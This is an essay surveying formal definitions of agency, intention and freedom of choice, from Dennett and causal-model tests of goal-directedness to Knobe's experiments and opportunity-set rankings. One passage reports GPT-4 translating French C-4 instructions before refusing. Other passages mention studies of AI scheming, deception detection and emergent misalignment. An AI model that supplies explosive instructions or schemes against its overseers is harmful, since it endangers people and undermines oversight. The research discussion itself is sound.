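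Usefulness depends on the user, so agency may too. *True believers* (Dennett, 1981), later a chapter of *The intentional stance*, describes two opposing views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that observers can guess at. On the other, it is more like having style, and whether someone has a belief depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Dennett argued that belief is objective but can be seen only by using a predictive strategy. He imagined Martians who can predict people particle by particle. An Earthling overhears a woman asking her husband on the telephone to bring home some wine, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. A Martian could make the same prediction through an enormous calculation, but the Earthling's success would look like magic to it. If one road were closed, the husband would take another, and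 the prediction would still come true. Dennett concluded that such patterns are really there, even for a being who doesn't need them to make predictions.

### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned usefulness into a probability. They describe a *device* by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. An observer starts with even odds, watches the system and applies Bayes's rule:

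P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

M(agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and M(device) is the same probability averaged over rules.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device follows a fixed rule that depends only on what is in front of it and its own last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, "agent" was about 940 times as probable as "device". "Agent" was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was strong evidence of a goal. A triangle that ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, was classified as a device. After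 100 random moves, neither explanation fitted well, and the probability of "device" was 92 per cent.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. "Device" won by a huge margin when the observer's hypotheses gave each agent a single fixed goal, but "agent" won by an even larger one when they allowed occasional changes of goal. A person who changes her mind can therefore look like a machine to an observer who hasn't allowed for this.

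Orseau and his co-authors discuss the rock and the thermostat only informally. A wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown rock follows a parabola, so the rock is a device. The thermostat is about equally likely to be an agent or a device, because "if the room is too cold, heat it" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A go-playing program is much more likely to be an agent, even if it only reacts to the position on the board, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than the enormous list of numbers that makes up its rule. The same reasoning favours calling a person an agent.

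How far the odds can favour "agent" over "device" depends on which devices the observer allows. If a device can be any computer program, one such program contains a goal and a planner and behaves exactly as the agent would. The device description is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for running time as well as length, which again gives the imitating program a large penalty.

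### Would it act differently?

A rock can happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and an observer who sees only what it does might conclude that it aims to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against Orseau's method. The paper proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

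To make this testable, they pair each ordinary variable in the causal model with a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its causes. An experimenter can then change one rule and see whether another changes in response.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It reaches the side it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30, so the mouse heads right. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has time to learn this, it heads left. It also heads left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now sends it the wrong way with probability 0.75. The mouse is an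 agent because its policy adapts both to where the cheese is likely to be and to how the ice affects its movement.

The method also identifies what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

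The model for a thermostat is short:

room temperature → switch → later temperature

A thermostat switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. While the heater is on, it warms the room by a degree an hour. Suppose the heater instead cools the room by a degree an hour. At 19 degrees the thermostat still switches it on, and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat's rule hasn't changed in response, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if the engineers had known about the altered heater before they designed the thermostat, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

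A falling rock fails the test because it takes the same path whether a mattress or a greenhouse lies below it. A person passes because, if someone tells her that the heating dial now works backwards, she turns it the other way. But she has to be told or find out for herself. Until then, she might spend an hour or two turning up a dial that is cooling the room, just as the thermostat would. The test's reliability therefore depends on how well the experimenter can inform the system, and its result can depend on how long he waits. A thermostat that could learn how its heater behaves would eventually reverse its switch and pass.

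The test helps with the music service that narrows a listener's taste. Kenton's team analysed a similar system, which recommends whatever it predicts people will click on. If its predictions come from records of past users, a change in how recommendations alter people's opinions would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. Its influence on opinions is then goal-directed, even if nobody at the company intended it. If the predictions came from a procedure that ignored such effects, the influence would be a by-product. Both systems have the same ordinary causal diagram, so telling them apart requires the mechanism variables.

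Kenton's team prove only that their procedure finds every agent and goal correctly if certain assumptions hold, including that the agents always choose optimally and that no two of them share a goal. When a human and a robot do share a goal, the procedure merges them into a single agent. This is awkward for a theory of usurpation, which needs two parties, because the procedure would treat an adviser and a client who wanted exactly the same thing as one agent. The test also covers only whether an agent responds to consequences, not where its wants came from, so the client in case 5 passes it both before and after the adviser's months of work.

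### How strongly does it pursue a goal?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues objected that Kenton's procedure finds an agent only when the causal model includes mechanism variables, even though one can write the same model without them. They also wanted a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. They proposed *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better one predicts a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

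A utility function alone does not say how reliably an agent pursues it. The measure therefore considers a range of imagined agents, from hopeless to perfect, each as random as its level of success allows. For a single decision, such an agent chooses option *d* with probability

π(*d*) = exp(β u(*d*)) / Σ exp(β u(*d*′))

where the sum runs over all the options *d*′. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent chooses the best option more and more reliably. MEG takes the β that best predicts the real system. It is the average logarithm of the probability that this imagined agent gives to what the system actually does, minus the same average for random guessing.

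A mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it four times in five. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is ln 2, which makes the imagined mouse succeed 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

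MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them leaves MEG unchanged, and that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect. In their small simulated world with a cliff, a perfect policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but only 16.8 when any of three squares would do, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal.

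MEG gives awkward results on the familiar test cases. A thermostat that always switches correctly scores up to 0.69 each time, and MEG adds up over decisions, so a thousand decisions could score 693. The client's choice among three jobs can score at most ln 3, or 1.10. The thermostat's larger total reflects more evidence and shouldn't be read as more agency. The rock scores zero if "down" is its only possible direction. But if the model also lists "up" as an option, the rock still goes down every time, a preference for low places predicts this perfectly, and it scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. The rock's result therefore depends on which options the modeller chose to list before calculating anything. MacDermott's team acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and suggest that interventions like Kenton's might separate true goals from accidental ones.

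A single number may not be enough to measure agency. In a post on the Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency, including how many options a system has, how much its actions influence, how quickly it adapts and how consistently it pursues a long-term goal. They rank a person above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. But the Go program AlphaGo is more consistent than people and has far fewer options, so not every pair of agents can be clearly ranked.

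### Predicting the result but not the steps

All these methods assume that the observer can work out which actions a goal requires, but often she can't. Someone playing chess against a grandmaster can predict that he will win but not which moves he will make, since if she could predict his moves she would play as well as he does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, called this state of knowledge *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much cleverer than himself. Another researcher, Abram Demski, turned it into a criterion for agency, by which something has *Vingean agency* for an observer who can predict what it will achieve but not how.

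Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Suppose there are ten junctions with three ways out of each. If he has no idea which way his friend will turn, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equally likely sequences of turns, or almost 16 bits of uncertainty. If he is 99 per cent sure that they will reach the airport, his uncertainty about whether they will is only 0.08 bits.

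A falling rock fails this test because its path is as predictable as its landing. A falling leaf seems to pass, because we can't predict how it will flutter but know it will end up on the ground. However, almost any path takes the leaf to the ground, whereas very few of the 59,049 routes lead to the airport. A workable version of the criterion must therefore require that most of the other available steps would not have led to the result.

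The criterion also makes agency depend on the observer's ignorance. A thermostat might be a Vingean agent to a child, but not to an electrician who can predict every click. The old friend who can predict the client's choices would find less agency in her than a stranger would. Vingean agency describes the experience of dealing with someone more capable than oneself well, but it is less suitable for deciding whose choices a person can take over.

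### Relative to a frame

All these tests require somebody to choose how to describe the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that an observer can decide whether a system meets each of these four conditions only after making a choice that nothing in the system forces. Together, the four choices form a *reference frame*.

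The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a man holding a stick shows that the boundary between an agent and the world is open, since one can count the stick as part of either. One can also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of keeping the room at 20. Ruling out such goals takes a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness. The same problem makes it hard to infer a person's particular goals from her behaviour. Whether a working thermostat adapts depends on what counts as a change, since its output varies with the temperature but the rule it follows stays the same.

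For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton's team, who had already conceded the point with an example about a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint that determines the thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if she leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if she leaves out the readings instead. In a simpler case from the Alignment Forum post, Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler, which then breaks. In a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, he now has no agency, though he can still walk round his garden.

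The natural reply is that a quantity can be relative and still exact, as velocity is and as Jaynes held entropy to be. A woman walking forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second moves at 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are exact, anyone can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting 30, and observers in both frames agree about whether she bumps into the man ahead of her. Abel's team would accept much of this, since they hope that someone will develop a rigorous mathematics of frames.

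The frame-dependence of agency is so far much less worked out than that of velocity. Abel's team offer a philosophical argument, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof. Nobody has a general rule for converting judgements about agency from one frame to another. Velocities can be converted in both directions, but the thermometer example suggests that judgements about agency may convert in only one. Someone with the full model can work out what the smaller ones will show, but someone who knows only about the thermometer and its readings can't reconstruct the blueprint.

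The four choices also differ in kind. Choosing a boundary or a set of variables is like choosing whether to measure motion relative to the carriage or the track. Deciding which goals are meaningful, or how much change counts as adaptation, is more like deciding how tall someone must be to count as tall. The word "tall" is vague however exactly height is measured, and changing the reference frame doesn't make it precise. A graded measure like MEG avoids the problem by giving a number and letting its users choose the cut-off.

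Whether someone's choice has been usurped depends especially on where we draw the boundary of the agent. A client who relies on an honest adviser as Bohr's man relies on his stick might reasonably count the adviser's reports as part of how she finds things out. If the boundary includes them both, they chose B together and no outsider took over the choice, but if it includes only her, an outsider's report settled what she believed. An observer can just as easily draw the boundary around the client and the liar, and no test for agency explains why the honest adviser may belong inside it and the liar does not.

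## Defining intent

Once an observer has decided where an agent begins and ends, she can ask what it is trying to bring about. The agent's wants alone don't answer this, because a man who wants his uncle dead can still kill him by accident. So a definition of intent has to connect what an agent wants with what it does and why it does it.

### What a definition has to capture

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opened *Intention* (1957) with three uses of the word. People have intentions for the future, they do things intentionally, and they do one thing with the intention of achieving another. She thought it implausible that the word has three different meanings, and took the temptation to think so as a sign that we are "pretty much in the dark about the character of the concept". Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads her book as mainly about acting with an intention, or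 doing something on purpose.

Her best-known example is a man pumping water that he knows is poisoned into the tank of a house. He moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people in the house. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can answer "to work the pump", and further questions lead step by step to the poisoning. Working the pump and filling the tank are therefore means. The pump also clicks, and his arm throws a shadow on a rockery. He may notice both, but they are side effects, because neither would be an answer to "why?".

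Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), concentrated on intentions for the future, which he treated as parts of plans. Someone who intends to do something has to work out how. She rules out other plans that would get in the way, keeps track of whether she is succeeding, and tries again if she isn't. Bratman used these roles of intention to distinguish two bomber pilots. One plans to kill children to frighten the enemy into surrender. The other plans to destroy a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. If the children leave before the raid, only the first pilot has to change his plan. He intends the deaths as a means, whereas the second pilot only foresees them.

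Holding a plan is also different from acting on purpose. A woman can intend for years to leave her job and never do it, and a driver can swerve round a dog on purpose without having planned to. Logicians have mostly tried to define the plans a person holds, while researchers who use causal models have tried to define the intention behind an action.

### A goal that the agent keeps

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's three roles into a logic. They wanted it to serve as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. In their logic an agent believes that certain futures are possible and chooses some of them, and its goals are whatever holds in every future it has chosen. It has *p* as a *persistent goal* when it meets these conditions:

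1. It has the goal that *p* become true later.
2. It believes that *p* is not true now.
3. It will not drop the goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it. The belief condition excludes doing it by accident. A second version also lets the agent drop a goal once the reason for it has gone. For example, a client who intends to join firm A only to work with a friend may give up the intention when the friend leaves.

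The logic distinguishes what a person intends from the side effects she expects. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. Every future she thinks possible that includes the filling also includes the pain, so the pain is one of her goals in the weak sense. But she isn't committed to it. If the dentist tells her about a new anaesthetic, she will drop the pain as a goal and keep the filling, so only the filling is a persistent goal.

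But suppose nobody mentions an anaesthetic and she goes through with the filling. She then keeps both goals until she believes both have come true, and the pain meets all three conditions, just as the filling does. The two differ only in what she would have done if she had heard of the anaesthetic, and the logic can't easily express what someone would have done. It also contains no utilities, so it can't represent how much she minds the pain.

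*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still defines intent as "choice with commitment" and lists Bratman's roles. *Intention is commitment with expectation*, a thesis on Cohen and Levesque's theory, points out that other logicians have taken intention as a basic concept that needs no definition. That approach may be good enough for someone designing an agent, who can write its intentions in, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what an existing agent intends.

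### If it were going to happen anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the agent would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. They make this precise with causal models, a utility function, and probabilities that represent the agent's uncertainty about the facts and the causal rules.

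The first definition covers when an agent intends the act itself. He must have had at least one other option, and no other option may have had a higher expected utility by his own estimate.

Their next definition covers the variables he acts in order to affect. Suppose he does *a*. He intends to affect the variables in a set *O* if *O* is part of some set *O′* for which

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O′* as it would be under *a*)

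and no smaller part of *O′* satisfies the same inequality. The maximum runs over the alternatives *a′* in a *reference set*, which the modeller chooses. In words, if he could have the variables in *O′* turn out just as they would after *a*, some alternative would be at least as good for him as *a*. He would have no further reason to do *a*. The requirement that *O′* contain nothing superfluous keeps side effects out.

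A sixth adviser works for firm C, in another town. Speaking to the client takes time and trouble, which lowers his utility by 1. If he speaks, she takes job C and leaves town, and he earns 10. If he says nothing, she takes job A and stays, and he earns nothing. The table gives his utility for each act under each outcome, with the outcome held fixed regardless of what he does.

| Guaranteed to happen | He speaks | He stays silent |
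|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| She takes job C | 9 | 10 |
| She leaves town | 9 | 0 |

If job C is guaranteed, silence is worth 10 and speaking only 9, so he intends her to take C. If only her departure is guaranteed (she might leave town and work for A from there), silence is worth 0, so he would still speak. Guaranteeing both would also make silence better, but guaranteeing the job is enough on its own, so the minimality condition removes her departure from the set and her leaving is a side effect.

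Once we know which variables he intends to affect, the last definition determines which values he intends them to take. It requires that he think the intended value possible and that no other possible value be better for him. Suppose he persuades clients only 60 per cent of the time. Speaking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If he stayed silent and her choice still turned out as it would after his speech, silence would be worth 6, more than speaking, so he intends to affect her choice. C is the best for him of the values her choice may take, so he intends her to take C, even if she turns him down.

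By the same reasoning, someone who buys a lottery ticket would intend to win five million dollars, even though winning is very unlikely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" is the better word. But lawyers have a reason to count unlikely outcomes as intended. Hal Ashton, who in 2022 listed requirements for a definition of intent for algorithms, argued that a person shouldn't escape a finding of intent because his attempt was unlikely to work. For example, a poor shot who fires at someone from a great distance still intends to hit him.

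The definition distinguishes some of the earlier advisers, but not all of them. An adviser who cares only that the client knows the truth about firm A would speak even if she were sure to take B, and would say nothing if she already knew. He intends her to know, and her taking B is a side effect. The adviser who selects truths to steer her intends her to take B, and intends her gloomy view of firm A as a means to that. But an honest adviser on commission also intends her to take B, and the liar may too, so an intention to change her choice can't distinguish counsel from deceit. The liar differs in the belief he wants her to have, which is why some definitions of deception include an intent to cause a false belief.

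#### What the modeller has to choose

The results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the adviser gets 5 from firm C when the client takes the job and 5 from a removal company when she leaves town, and he wants both payments. Taking the job makes her leave, so if the job is guaranteed he receives both payments anyway, and silence is worth 10 to him while giving the advice is worth 9. Because guaranteeing the job is enough to make silence the better option, the definition again treats her departure as a side effect, although half his income depends on it.

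Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same fault in their example of a student who studies to get good grades and, through them, a job, and they repaired it by adding a variable. In the adviser's case, a new variable can separate the client's taking the job from firm C's payment. Guaranteeing only the payment, or only her departure, makes silence worth 5, less than 9. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 10. The payment and the departure now form a minimal set, so he intends both, and he still intends her to take the job.

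The repair is reasonable, but someone has to notice that the model needs it. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, he intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, he intends the death too. They think the single variable is right when the man can't imagine the collision without the death. But a defendant can always claim that he imagined them separately.

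Intent also depends on the reference set. Suppose a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, one that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing her 3, pleasing them 2, and working −1. He takes the first job, worth 7. Compared with no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, since he would stay home only if both were guaranteed anyway. Compared with the second job, which everyone expected him to take, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way. People make the same distinction in ordinary speech. "Why did you take that job?" can be a question about working at all or about turning down the other offer, and it has a different true answer in each case. The dependence on a reference set is therefore not a serious problem, provided the person asking makes clear which comparison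 she means.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge a larger assumption, that agents maximise expected utility. People don't have complete utilities and probabilities, and even for someone who did, maximising expected utility isn't obviously the right rule. The definition gives exact results about an idealised agent, so anyone applying it to a real agent must argue that the two are similar enough.

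### Reading intent from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, kept the central idea of the 2018 definition and corrected two faults in its last step, which picks the best possible value. Suppose a video service earns more when people watch. Occasionally a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which earns the service the most, but the service can't make this happen. Under the 2018 definition, the service intends this outcome because it is the best possible one, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that it chose its videos to produce.

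Their remedy is to guarantee an outcome only in certain circumstances. Suppose the adviser doesn't know whether the client's husband is moving to the town where firm C is. There is a 30 per cent chance that he is, in which case the client will take job C whatever the adviser does. Speaking is worth 9 and silence is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If job C is guaranteed only in the circumstances where the husband stays put, the value of silence rises to 10, so the adviser intends the client to take job C in those circumstances. Where the husband is moving, the client would take job C anyway, so a guarantee changes nothing and the minimality condition excludes those circumstances from what the adviser intends.

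From this definition Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision was a cause of it. The outcome must also lie on a causal path from the decision to something the agent values. In Anscombe's example, the poisoning lies on such a path but the clicking of the pump doesn't. The definition captures only what lawyers call direct intent, so someone who bombs an airliner for the insurance money doesn't intend the passengers' deaths. Ashton wanted a way to count such deaths as intended, in line with the law's notion of indirect intent.

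An observer usually can't see an agent's beliefs or utilities, so Ward's team also give a test that needs neither. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. The adviser stops speaking once he learns that the client is certain to take C, which shows that he was speaking to get her to take it. Ward's team prove that the test agrees with the first definition when the agent always does what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and departs from its alternative only when doing so is strictly better. The test works here because speaking has a small cost. If speech were free, the adviser would earn 10 whether or not he spoke once C was certain. He might keep talking, and the observer would wrongly conclude that he had never intended her to take C.

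#### Tests on learning systems

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Other researchers had found that an agent trained with the coin always at the far right carried on to the right-hand end even when they put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues concede that a full test would have to check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is not feasible.

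Ward's team also tried the test on GPT-4, an older language model. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and the model's answer was to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, its answer was to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. The team took this as evidence that the model had intended him to get medical help. In a second demonstration, they gave the model the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped trying when he said "banana" and continued when he said "apple".

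In a third exchange, the model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user made the same request and added that he already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was fixed, so on a naive reading it had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the mention of C-4 may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness. A further prompt that named the explosive, without claiming that the user already knew how to make it, would have helped to show whether the name alone caused the refusal. Researchers can move the coin in a video game without changing anything else, but a sentence added to a language model's prompt can alter what the model takes to be true as well as what it is trying to do.

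According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), it can be much harder to attribute beliefs to language models than to people or animals, because a model's beliefs change so easily with context and because it often treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects that studies of scheming by AI systems often use the language of beliefs and goals when their findings don't support it. One model can take on many characters, so even clear evidence of an intention doesn't settle whether it belongs to the model or to the character it is playing.

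Careful experimental design can remove some of these difficulties. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combined what models said they preferred with tests of what they did. The experiments gave the models no hint of what the user wanted, since a model trained to be helpful may echo the user's wishes instead of revealing its own. They couldn't rule out that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. These two precautions would still improve Ward's demonstrations, which rest on a few exchanges whose wording could easily have affected the answers.

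*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes a different test of "intention", which gives models hypothetical choices on six scales, such as honest against dishonest and harmless against harmful. One question asks what the model would prefer when harm is a possible side effect of its actions, and the bad answer is "accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals". A definition of intent should separate accepting harm from increasing it on purpose, but this answer combines them, so it can't show which a model would do. Questions like these may still reveal a model's general disposition, but finding out what it intends requires fixing an outcome and watching what the model does next.

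### The climber and the uncle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who wants his uncle dead and is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought of it agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. His desire caused the death he desired, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

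The definitions based on causal models deal with this case easily. The driver didn't believe that the pedestrian was his uncle, so given his beliefs and preferences, hitting the man was worse than not hitting him. Under these definitions, he therefore intended neither the collision nor the death.

Donald Davidson's example, from *Freedom to Act* (1973), is harder because it involves no mistake. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hands slacken and the man falls. They cause exactly what they give him a reason to do, yet he never chooses to do it. The philosopher Bill Brewer says that the letting go doesn't depend on the climber's having these reasons "in the right way". Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

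Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that the climber had no alternative when he let go. Under their definition, an agent without alternatives doesn't intend his act, which is the right result here. But the modeller must already know that he couldn't have held on. Suppose she instead gives him two options, letting go, worth 10, and holding on, worth 0. Letting go is then the best option, but holding on would be just as good if someone else were certain to take the weight, so by the definition the climber intends to be rid of it. The result therefore depends on whether the modeller thinks he had control of his hands, which the example was supposed to test.

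The behavioural test does no better. If the climber is told beforehand that a rescuer is about to take his partner's weight, the terrible thought never occurs to him and his hands stay firm. An observer sees his behaviour change once the outcome is guaranteed, so by this test he intended to drop his partner.

A later intervention might distinguish him from a murderer. If the rescuer shouts at the last second that he has the weight, a man who is letting go on purpose can tighten his grip again, while the unnerved man's hands go on slipping. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt similarly argued that someone is acting when he guides his movement, so that he could correct it as it happens. One could model guidance as a series of decisions over time, but Ward's definition covers a single decision and has not yet been extended to several. Even an extended model would need to distinguish the climber's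 guidance from a reflex that makes the same correction, as when a hand tightens on a slipping glass before its owner has noticed.

*On deviant causal chains* argues that philosophers don't need a general criterion. That is plausible in a courtroom, where a jury can decide after hearing how the climber's hands came to open. A formal definition does need one, because it has to classify every case that fits its terms. A definition without one could still be useful for agents whose decisions always control what they do, such as a chess program, whose moves aren't caused by nervousness.

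### The chairman and the environment

All the definitions so far assume that what a person intends depends on his mind and his situation, not on whether we approve. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested whether people use the word "intentionally" that way. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story, assigned at random. In the first, the chairman of a company hears about a new programme that will increase profits and also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The company goes ahead, and the programme harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help" throughout.

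In the harm version, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but in the help version only 23 per cent said that he had helped it intentionally. In both versions he foresaw the effect and was indifferent to it.

A second experiment, with 42 people, moved the story to a battlefield. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad to the top. In one version this puts the soldiers in the line of fire, and 77 per cent said that he had intentionally put them in danger. In the other it takes them out of the line of fire, and 30 per cent said that he had intentionally taken them out of danger. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame in the harm versions and 1.4 for praise in the help versions. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53).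 *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the later work, cites replications with many other stories, in different cultures and among people of different ages.

Under the definitions based on causal models, neither chairman intends his programme's effect on the environment. Neither places any value on the environment, so guaranteeing the harm or the help can't make dropping the programme any more attractive, whatever alternatives are in the reference set. Most people agree that the chairman doesn't intend the help, but they think he does intend the harm.

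Knobe took his results to suggest that moral considerations help determine how people use the word "intentionally". If moral considerations are part of the concept itself, no definition that mentions only the agent's beliefs, wants and options can match it. A definition would also need a standard of what is good and bad. People who disagree about morals would then disagree about what the chairman did intentionally, even if they agreed on every fact about his mind.

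But a consistent pattern in what people say needn't come from the concept of intentional action. Knobe himself wrote that ordinary language is no "court of final appeal". Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted his finding about ordinary language but questioned what it reveals about the concept. Answering "no, not intentionally" about the polluting chairman sounds like letting him off, so people may say "yes" in order to blame him. Anger may also distort their judgement. The many replications don't settle this, since visual illusions replicate too. The correlation with blame doesn't settle it either, because people might blame him more for what they already think he did intentionally. A better test would be whether people stand by their answers after they see the two stories side by side and learn that one word made the difference.

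The effect may not be about morals. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) proposes that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts for the sake of profit, and that they count such costs as intentional. It compares two cases in which nobody does anything wrong. In one, a man who wants the largest drink in a shop hears that it now costs a dollar more, and buys it without caring about the dollar. In the other, the drink comes with a free commemorative cup. People readily agree that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but they are less ready to say that he got the cup intentionally.

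Knobe also asked whether the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally*, which is not quite the same as asking whether he intended to harm it. Bratman had already argued that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it. A runner who enters a marathon in treasured shoes, knowing that the race will wear them out, wears them out intentionally, even though that isn't why he runs and he would rather they survived. Ward and colleagues likewise set intentional action aside and define only the intention with which someone acts. A person can therefore accept their definition and still agree with the 82 per cent who said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

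## Measuring how much choice a person has

Definitions of intent describe what the adviser is trying to do, but the client can make a genuine choice only if she has more than one option. In case 4 she takes B because it is the only option left, whatever the adviser intended. Economists have tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person, and computer scientists have tried to do so in bits.

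### Counting the options

The simplest measure is the number of options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that three modest-looking axioms leave room for no other. They ranked sets of options, from which a person picks one, by how much freedom of choice each set gives:

1. *Indifference between no-choice situations.* Any two sets with only one option give the same freedom.
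2. *Strict monotonicity.* Two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets that both lack it doesn't change how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive (whenever set A ranks at least as high as set B, and B at least as high as set C, A ranks at least as high as C), then one set gives at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many options.

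The job offers show why. By the first axiom, {A} and {B} rank equally, so by independence they still rank equally when C is added to both, giving {A, C} and {B, C}. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that all pairs rank equally, and then that all sets of three do. By the second axiom, {A, B} ranks above {A}, so by independence {A, B, C} ranks above {A, C}, and therefore above every other pair. Repeating the argument covers sets of any size.

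Amartya Sen objected that the rule ignores what the options are worth. Under the rule, a choice among three things a person finds bad, awful and gruesome gives her as much freedom as a choice among three she finds good, excellent and superb. Three more job offers that the client would never take would double her freedom. Sen therefore rejected the first two axioms. He argued that a worthless extra option need not add any freedom, and that having to do what one would gladly have chosen is different from having to do what one dreads.

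The third axiom, independence, has a problem with near-identical options. Suppose firm B offers the same job on its second floor (B2) or its third (B3). If {A} and {B2} give equal freedom, independence implies that {A, B3} and {B2, B3} do too. But {A, B3} offers two kinds of work, while {B2, B3} offers little more than a choice of floor. Pattanaik and Xu raised this problem themselves, using the example of a train, a blue car and a red car.

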